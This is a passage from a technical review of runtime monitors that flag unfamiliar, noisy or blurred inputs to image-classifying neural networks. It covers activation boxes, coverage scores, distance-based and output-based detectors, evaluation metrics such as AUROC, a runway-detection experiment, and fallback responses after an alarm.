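Here δ is a small safety margin. The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's activation falls outside its range. It stores only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of reference images.

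A single box also accepts combinations of activations that never occurred in the reference images. If half of those images activate only neuron A and the other half only neuron B, the box accepts an image that activates both. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters of similar activations and build a box for each cluster. Their monitor checks several layers near the output and raises an alarm if, at any of these layers, the image's activations fall outside every box for the predicted class. The check takes less than a millisecond per image.

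Large layers cause many false alarms if there is no margin. With n reference images, the chance that a new image from the same source sets a new high or low for a given neuron is 2/(n + 1). For N independent neurons, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^N

If neurons were independent, a new image from the same distribution as 1,000 reference images would have a 7.7% chance of putting at least one of 40 neurons outside its reference range. With 2,048 neurons, the chance would be 98%. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers these figures, but developers still need to widen the ranges or monitor a smaller layer. They can also raise an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons are out of range, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe.

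Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replace the yes/no answer with a score,

d = max over j of | a(j) − c(j) | / r(j)

where a(j) is the new activation, c(j) the centre of the cluster and r(j) the radius of its box. An activation of 8 for a neuron with centre 5 and radius 2 gives a score of 1.5. Their threshold starts at 1 and is later adjusted for each class, using correct labels from a person. Developers could also set it from held-out validation images to get a chosen rate of false alarms.

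### A guarantee for small changes

On a laboratory race track, slight changes in lighting during the day made activation monitors raise too many false alarms, and adding validation data to the reference did not solve the problem. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) therefore presents a monitor that provably ignores changes up to a chosen size.

For each reference image, the method calculates how far every monitored activation could move if each input changed by at most Δ. Each weighted sum can rise or fall by at most Δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The method applies max(0, ·) to both ends of this range and uses the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer. A box monitor stores the lowest and highest values in these ranges across all reference images. An on/off monitor accepts both 0 and 1 for a neuron that could be either off or on within its range. For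 example, if each pixel can change by two brightness levels, a sum of 5 from the detail filter (−1, 2, −1) could become anything from −3 to 13, so the neuron could be off or on.

The monitor is then guaranteed to raise no alarm for any image whose inputs are all within Δ of those of a reference image. In the race-track test, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the version with the guarantee on 0.125%. At ten images a second, this reduces false alarms from an average of one every 16 seconds to one every 80. Both monitors detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, about equally well, although Cheng gives no detection rates.

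When Δ is applied to pixels, this guarantee covers only near-copies of the reference images, because even a noise-free photograph of a different street differs from all of them by far more than Δ at many pixels. Developers can instead apply Δ to the activations of a later layer, where different photographs may be more similar, but Δ then no longer corresponds to a known amount of noise.

A limit on how much each pixel value can change is also poorly suited to random noise. Among the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour picture, the largest noise draw is typically about 4.5 standard deviations, so covering noise with σ = 3 would require a Δ of about 14 levels. The ranges must then cover the case where every value changes by the full 14 levels in the most harmful direction, which makes them very wide. Wide ranges prevent false alarms but also correct ones, and Cheng found that some monitors with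 no false alarms raised few alarms at all.

### Neuron activation coverage

A box monitor treats every value inside a neuron's range as equally normal, even if no reference image produced a value near it. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measures how often the reference images produced similar values.

They first combine each activation z with its influence on the answer,

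state = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · z · ∂D/∂z))

where D measures how far the network's output is from giving every class the same probability, and α controls how sharply the formula separates small differences. They then divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and count how many reference images fall in each. If κ is the density of reference images in the new image's interval, the neuron's coverage is

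coverage = min(κ, r) / r

where r is the density that counts as fully covered. With 1,000 reference images, 50 intervals and r = 1, an interval with ten images has a density of 10 / 1,000 / 0.02 = 0.5 and a coverage of 0.5. An interval with 20 or more images has a coverage of 1, and an empty one has 0. The monitor averages the coverage over the neurons of each layer, adds up the layers, and raises an alarm if the total is below a threshold.

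Liu and colleagues used 50,000 training images as the reference for a vision transformer but needed only 1,000 for two ResNets, and a validation set could easily supply that many. The monitor stores one count per interval for each neuron. For every image, it also has to calculate how D responds to each activation, which adds computing time.

To compare layers, Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, that share was 26.9% using only the last main block of ResNet-50 and 22.5% using all four. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 85.8% to 40.1%. The share also depends on the method's settings, which they chose on validation data. On CIFAR-10, using only the last block, the share was 23.5% for α = 100 and 92.7% for α = 1,000.

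### Distance from the average

A third approach treats the embedding as a point and measures its distance from the reference images. Plain distance is misleading if some neurons vary much more than others or if neurons rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding of a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together.

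Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that gives +2 and +2 has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean, while one that gives +2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, because the neurons normally rise together but have moved in opposite directions. Checking each neuron separately would accept both images.

The monitor stores an average for each class and usually one covariance matrix for all classes, then measures a new image's distance to the nearest class average. For ResNet-50's embedding, the matrix has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million. The matrix has no inverse unless there are more reference images than neurons, so 1,000 validation images would be too few without first reducing the number of dimensions. The method can also use earlier layers.

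The distance fully describes how unusual an embedding is only if each class's embeddings follow a normal distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the embeddings did not. Developers should therefore set the threshold from held-out images rather than from the normal distribution. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan make the same point about single neurons. In a normal distribution, 0.3% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, but in other distributions up to 11% can.

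### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid any assumption about the distribution by comparing the new image with individual reference images. They first divide each embedding by its length, z = h / ‖h‖, and then compute

r(k) = ‖ z(new) − z(k) ‖

where z(k) is the kth closest reference embedding. The monitor raises an alarm if this distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 95% of familiar images pass. They use the second-to-last layer, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, and training images as the reference. With only 100 validation images per class, the 50th neighbour would be halfway through a class, so k should be smaller.

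*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate, using the distances between the reference images and their neighbours. Developers have to exclude each image from its own list of neighbours. Otherwise its nearest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero, and the threshold comes out too low.

This monitor has to store every reference embedding. At four bytes per number, 50,000 ResNet-50 embeddings take about 410 megabytes, and embeddings for the whole ImageNet training set take 10.5 gigabytes. Search software can still find the neighbours in milliseconds.

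Dividing the embedding by its length can hide image degradation from the monitor. If blur weakened every activation in the embedding by the same proportion, the rescaled embedding would not change.

### Scores computed from the output

The simplest alternatives need no stored activations. The confidence of most classifiers comes from applying the softmax function to the class scores s,

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(C)))

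and a monitor can raise an alarm if the highest probability is too low. Researchers use this as a baseline because it costs almost nothing, but networks are often confident about images they were never meant to see. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. It assigned a probability above 95% to one of the digits for about 4,000 of them.

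Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The scores 10, 5 and 5 give the same highest probability, 98.7%, as 6, 1 and 1. The energy score keeps the overall level:

energy = −log(exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(C)))

The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −6.0 for the second. A monitor that raises an alarm at high energy can therefore accept the first image and reject the second.

### Alarms for harmless changes

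Noise and blur can move an embedding in many directions that do not affect the ranking of the classes, but a distance monitor responds to all of them. Suppose noise moves ResNet-50's embedding by 10 units in a random direction. The embedding typically moves only 10/√2,048, or 0.22 units, along the direction that separates the two leading classes. The monitor registers a distance of 10, although the network's decision has hardly changed.

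On/off patterns have a similar problem with neurons close to zero. A fall from 0.1 to 0 flips a bit, just as a fall from 50 to 0 does. If noise flips each of 40 neurons with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, 32% of noisy copies differ from their clean pattern in more than two places. The monitor flags each of these copies unless it is within two places of another stored pattern, even if the network classifies it correctly.

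Blur can cause the opposite mistake. When it pushes activations towards zero, they stay inside a box whose lower limit is zero. A box monitor is therefore more likely to detect noise that raises activations than blur that lowers them. An on/off monitor has a better chance of detecting blur, because blur may switch off a new combination of neurons. Corruption can also make embeddings more alike, as it does in CLIP. If they move towards the average embedding of the reference images, their Mahalanobis distance falls and degraded images appear more typical than sharp ones. A second threshold for unusually small distances would catch some of these.

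Developers can reduce false alarms by including degraded validation images in the reference. If the tested domain includes noise of up to 15 brightness levels, the reference should include images with that much noise that the network classified correctly. The monitor then accepts activation changes that did not cause errors in testing. But a larger reference may also make the monitor accept images on which the network fails, so developers have to check the monitor on degraded images that are not in the reference.

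Another remedy is to give more weight to neurons that affect the answer, as the coverage method does. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 35.7% of unfamiliar images passed when the monitor used activations alone, and 16.6% passed when it also used each neuron's influence on the answer. The unfamiliar images were photographs from another collection, so the test does not show how much the weighting helps with noise or blur.

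Developers can also train a second network to check the activations. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes such a monitor, which takes 15 milliseconds per image and uses 5.2 megabytes of memory. In principle, a monitor like this can learn which changes in the activations matter, but it needs examples of failures to learn from and may miss failures caused by a new kind of damage.

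### When the network discards the evidence

An activation monitor can only detect a change that reaches the activations it watches. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that networks trained on one narrow type of picture lose the information that would identify other types. They divide an image into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which identify the type of picture, such as an X-ray or a satellite photograph. They assume that the two are independent and that training minimises

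I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where x is the image, z the embedding, y the label, and β a constant. I(a; b) is mutual information, the number of bits that a provides about b. The first term penalises everything that the embedding records about the image, while the second rewards information about the label.

All embeddings that contain enough information to predict the label have the same second term, so the best of them contains the least information. If every training picture is an X-ray, including domain features increases the first term without improving the prediction. For example, an embedding needs two bits to distinguish four equally common diagnoses, and three if it also includes one independent bit about the type of picture. The best embedding therefore contains no information about domain features.

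Real networks do not compress this completely, so Yang, Kar and colleagues also use Fano's inequality, which limits what anyone can do with partial information. For two equally common types of picture, the error rate e in telling them apart satisfies

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where I is the information that the embedding retains about the type. With half a bit, at least 11% of the decisions are wrong. With a tenth of a bit, at least 32% are.

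The theorem concerns information measured over the training images, so it does not determine how a network responds to features absent from them. Noise, for example, can strongly activate a network trained without it. But a weaker version of the claim fits the experiments with JPEG settings, in which the deeper blocks of ResNet-50 removed part of the compression trace unless it helped to predict the label. Also monitoring activations in earlier layers may therefore detect processing that has left little trace in the embedding.

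Yang, Kar and colleagues tested monitors on 11 narrow collections, including tissue samples, satellite images and photographs of food. They trained networks on two thirds of the classes in each collection, then checked whether the monitors could detect pictures of the remaining classes and pictures from unrelated datasets, such as handwritten digits, street numbers and chest X-rays.

Their proposed solution is a filter that uses a second network, a small version of DINOv2 whose weights they leave unchanged. It works in two stages:

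1. Compute the distance from the new image to its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's embeddings. Reject the image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances for the training images.
2. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary monitor that uses the activations of the trained classifier.

The next table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The classifier is a ResNet-50, and the averages exclude a collection of rock photographs.

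| Monitor | Remaining classes (%) | Other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Energy | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in the classifier | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbours in unchanged DINOv2 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours in the classifier | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 60.0 | 11.8 |

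The filter greatly improves the detection of other datasets but makes almost no difference for new classes from the same collection. A further comparison supports the idea that narrow training causes the loss, although DINOv2 might do well simply because it has seen many kinds of pictures. After the researchers trained DINOv2 on the narrow collections, 25.4% of pictures from other datasets passed the nearest-neighbour check, compared with 0.9% before. However, the information may still be present in a form that the monitor does not use, as Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge.

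The filter did poorly on the rock photographs, where 52.5% of pictures from other datasets still passed when nearest neighbours formed the second stage. The rock collection contains some odd pictures, such as one of a marble countertop, and their large distances raised the threshold. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile cut the share of outside pictures that passed to 27.9%, but it also raises the share of familiar images that the filter rejects from about 1% to 2%.

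None of these tests used noise, blur or compression, and DINOv2 may be a poor choice for detecting them. It is a self-supervised encoder, and in Ramos and colleagues' experiments such encoders generally retained the least information about how an image had been processed, so an encoder trained on captions might do better. Before relying on either, developers can add known amounts of noise, blur and compression to validation images and check how much the distance to the nearest neighbours increases.

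## How well the checks predict errors

An alarm can mean that an image is unlike the reference data or that the network is likely to get it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the first is a poor proxy for the second, although papers often treat them as the same because networks tend to do better on familiar images. They want researchers to measure how well a monitor stops wrong answers, since that is its purpose.

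### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A check that flags unfamiliar images can discard correct answers, because a network may still name the object in such an image correctly. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss the network's errors on ordinary images.

It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, a ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when they raised the brightness factor from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. These figures show no clear point at which the pictures become out-of-distribution. Rejecting all pictures at factor 2 would discard about four right answers for every error it stopped.

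To test the argument, the researchers paired each of three image collections with nine sets of altered or unfamiliar pictures. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three adversarial images. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 cases. The researchers simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every altered or unfamiliar picture and accepted every original test picture. With new objects, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the cases. With degraded copies, it missed a larger share and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

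In the brightness example, the network makes 630 errors on 10,000 originals and 4,480 on 10,000 copies brightened by a factor of 3. A perfect detector, which rejects every copy and no originals, stops 88% of all errors, but the network is wrong on only 45% of the rejected pictures. If brightened copies make up 1% of the pictures, the detector stops only about 7% of the errors, because nearly all of them occur on originals.

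Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. A box monitor caught the largest share of errors, which the usual test with unfamiliar images did not show. Leaving misclassified training images out of its reference raised that share from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that flagged actual errors stayed at 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of alarm thresholds, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the images come from.

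In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's confidence and activations are not reliable evidence that an image comes from a different source either. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, because training had never required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet networks, confidence-based checks that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

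When a check fails to flag a new kind of object, it also misses an error, because every label the network can give is wrong. But detecting unfamiliar images and predicting errors are conflicting goals when a picture is familiar but hard to label. Li, Lu and colleagues found that networks were unusually uncertain about ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply. Flagging such a photograph as unfamiliar is a mistake, but the flag may help predict errors.

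### Detection rates, false alarms and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of bad images that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good images that do. "Bad" can mean outside the tested domain or wrongly classified, so a published rate is meaningful only if readers know which definition was used. Raising the alarm threshold lowers both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC for dogs was 0.537.

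Another common figure, FPR@95, has two meanings. Li, Lu and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar images that pass the check when 95% of familiar ones do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of monitors, defines unfamiliar images as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that trigger an alarm when 95% of unfamiliar ones do.

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common bad images are, which none of these measures reflects. Suppose a camera records a million frames, of which 1,000 lie outside the tested domain, and a monitor detects 95% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

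| Frames | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 950 | 50 |
| Inside the domain | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of 50,900 alarms are real, or about one in 54. Yet the monitor is very good by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 0.99 if both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until half of the alarms are real would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, but it would also reduce the detection rate to 50%.

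At the original threshold, the monitor raises about 53 false alarms for each real one, but it is still worth using if missing a bad frame does more than 53 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify a detector's requirements as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". Developers can easily measure the false-positive rate on validation images, but the true-positive (detection) rate is harder to measure because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore concludes that general detectors have no absolute detection rate, although developers can compare them on particular datasets.

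Specific checks are easier to quantify. In that paper's example, half of the out-of-domain cases involve a car that has left Germany, and a location check detects 99% of those, so it detects at least 49.5% of all out-of-domain cases. Developers can also measure how often a check detects a given amount of noise or blur, but not how often it will detect a kind of damage nobody anticipated.

### Whether to flag mild damage

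Researchers disagree about what a monitor should do with a slightly noisy or blurred picture of a familiar object. *ImageNet-OOD* describes three conventions. Generalized ODIN, a 2020 method, treated every image with covariate shift as out-of-distribution. Later work treated them all as in-distribution, on the grounds that a network should cope with them. In failure detection research, the monitor should accept images that the network classifies correctly and reject the others.

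The "full-spectrum" test by Zhang, Yang and colleagues requires a monitor to flag new kinds of object but accept degraded pictures of known ones. They reason that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. The pictures the monitor should accept include 10,000 from ImageNet-C, along with artistic renditions and newly collected photographs.

Most monitors did much worse on this test. With ResNet-50 and new objects that are hard to tell from familiar ones, the AUROC of the highest softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The AUROC of MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups, fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best result was 0.697, from a network trained on mixtures of altered pictures.

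These scores penalise some useful alarms. A monitor loses points for flagging a blurry dog even if the network calls it a cat. ResNet-50 was right on only 54% of the images that a monitor should accept under the full-spectrum test, so a monitor with a perfect score would also accept the 46% that ResNet-50 got wrong. Scoring monitors this way makes sense for a program that looks for new kinds of object, but such a program needs a separate check on image quality.

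Li, Lu and colleagues also prefer networks that handle noisy images to monitors that flag them. Training a ResNet-18 to be uncertain about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. They add that if a network is designed to give the same output despite noise, that output cannot also be used to detect the noise. This is a good reason to measure noise in the pixels.

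Hodge and colleagues, writing as safety engineers, accept that a system may handle an unfamiliar image safely, but point out that its documented safety argument covers only the intended domain. Dario and colleagues likewise defend rejecting corrupted images as a precaution, and accept losing right answers because such images are rare. That reasoning fails if the corruption is permanent, since a camera with a slightly noisy sensor would trigger an alarm on every frame.

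Developers should choose between these rules according to how much harm an error would do. A photo-search program can accept mildly blurred pictures, because a wrong result does little harm and the user can see it. Rejecting them makes more sense on an aircraft that has another way to find the runway. Ideally, both systems would accept an image only if the network is right, but the right answer is unknown in use, so developers have to rely on an imperfect error predictor.

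Developers can settle much of the dispute for a particular system by measuring its accuracy on validation images with added noise and blur. If accuracy is high enough at a given level of noise or blur, images at that level belong to the tested domain and there is no reason to flag them. If it is too low, the developers have evidence for an alarm.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on their runway-finding task. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or marked something that was not there. A mark was correct only if its overlap with the true rectangle was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

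The monitors worked in sequence:

1. The position monitor checked the aircraft's distance and angles against the design domain, using data from other sensors.
2. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It raised an alarm if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
3. The activation monitor, a box monitor built from the last-layer values of correct detections in training, ran after the network.

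The researchers used three metrics, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right but the monitor rejects. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

| Monitors | Safety gain (%) | Residual hazard (%) | Availability cost (%) | Errors among accepted images (%) |
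|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Activation | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Position + image | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Position + activation | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Image + activation | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The position monitor rejected 23% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers. The image monitor rejected 20% of the errors and 19% of the correct answers. Both predicted errors little better than rejecting images at random, though the position monitor is still useful for enforcing the design limits. The activation monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct answers.

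Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at the same rates as these, would stop about 51% of the errors, whereas these together stopped 48%. The similarity between the combined gain and the sum therefore shows that the monitors' alarms overlap little, but not that each monitor detects a different kind of error. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images, and the accepted images still had an error rate of 17.7%. The activation monitor alone rejected only 11% of the images and left an error rate of 18.1%.

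In a second experiment, the researchers applied brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise to the test images, at three strengths each. The next table, calculated from their results, gives the shares of wrong and of right answers that each monitor rejected.

| Damage | Network wrong (%) | Image monitor, wrong / right rejected (%) | Activation monitor, wrong / right rejected (%) |
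|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6 | 30 / 35 | 22 / 11 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 100 / 100 | 22 / 20 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 16 / 22 | 16 / 18 |
| Fog, large | 29.3 | 96 / 94 | 27 / 13 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9 | 100 / 100 | 12 / 17 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0 | 100 / 100 | 6 / 37 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 100 / 100 | 6 / 46 |

The image monitor detected even the lowest level of noise but missed most images with medium frosted blur. Frosted blur shuffles pixels, which may leave enough edges for an image to look normal on the monitor's four measures.

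Within any one type and strength of damage, the image monitor rejected right and wrong answers at similar rates. It helps predict errors by separating damaged images from clean ones. If half the images were clean and half had medium noise, it would reject 80% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones.

Under noise, the activation monitor was more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one, probably because it checks only the objects that the network detects. When noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing, so the monitor raises no alarm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check that could avoid this problem by discarding a prediction if the internal features that the model is known to rely on are absent.

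Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out damaged images before the network runs and using the activation monitor on the rest. They also conclude that these monitors reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Comparing monitors across networks

No monitor has proved best in every test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.906 on the harder unfamiliar images, while ASH, which removes or rescales activations, had 0.753. With ImageNet and a larger network, ASH did better, scoring 0.782 compared with 0.711 for nearest neighbours.

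Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in such reversals. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer, using four image collections and several training methods. They measured errors on familiar pictures separately from the detection of unfamiliar ones.

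For both types of network, simple scores based on class probabilities were best at predicting errors on familiar pictures. Other scores were better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. For VGG-13, energy and the highest class score worked best when the unfamiliar pictures were similar to the familiar ones, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings did better when they were very different. For the transformer, the best scores often measured how much of an embedding is not explained by the main patterns in the training data.

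The researchers then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network, using eight measurements of how its embeddings and final-layer weights are arranged. They fitted the method on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18. The gap between the best score on the predicted shortlist and the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score. Much of this gain comes from the shortlist having about eight scores instead of one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the gap was 36% to 65% smaller. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

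The unfamiliar pictures in that study showed scenes, textures and house numbers, without added noise or blur. Several newer tests do include corruption:

- *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, adds Gaussian noise at five strengths in one of its tests. More noise generally made unfamiliar objects harder to detect. Nearest neighbours were an exception, improving at the two highest strengths for the more distant kinds of unfamiliar image.
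- *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity to both familiar and unfamiliar images.
- *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) also corrupts both groups. A detector based on CLIP kept a fairly stable AUROC under most noise and blur, with larger drops under impulse noise.
- *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) simulates sensor failure with dead pixels and stripes. It reports an FPR@95 of 3.30% for its own method, which checks images in stages, and 40.13% for the energy score.

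When a test corrupts images of both known and new objects, a high score means that the monitor can still separate the two groups. It does not mean that the monitor detects the corruption or that the network classifies the known objects correctly. The CLIP detector's stability is an advantage under the full-spectrum convention but a drawback in a noise alarm.

### What a system can do after an alarm

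The simplest response to an alarm is to take another picture, which helps when the problem is temporary, such as motion blur. If blur spoils one picture in 50, independently each time, it will spoil two attempts only once in 2,500. A scratched lens will spoil the second picture too, so a system should limit the number of attempts and treat repeated alarms as a sign of a fault.

Video systems can also wait for several alarms in a row before responding. If each frame has a 5% chance of a false alarm and frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.0125%. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the actual improvement is smaller, and waiting delays the response to a real problem.

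Asking a person is practical only if alarms are infrequent. At ten frames a second, the million frames in the earlier example cover about 28 hours, but reviewing all 50,900 alarms at ten seconds each would take 141 hours. A hospital that processes a few hundred scans a day could review every alarm, if the reviewer can see the original image and has enough time to judge it.

If nobody can answer in time, the system needs a fallback. Hodge and colleagues describe safe modes with reduced performance. A car might slow down, for example, and an aircraft might hand control to the pilot. The fallback should not depend on the same camera as the main system, or the same damage may disable both. The fallback also carries its own risks, so developers have to treat false alarms as a safety problem.

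Hodge and colleagues also recommend investigating new situations afterwards and adding them to future training data. The design domain and safety documents may then need updating. Developers should label some of these cases and keep them out of training, to test whether the next network handles them. They also need a random sample of images that raised no alarm, because more than half of the network's errors in the runway experiment passed all three monitors. A collection built only from alarms would contain none of those errors.
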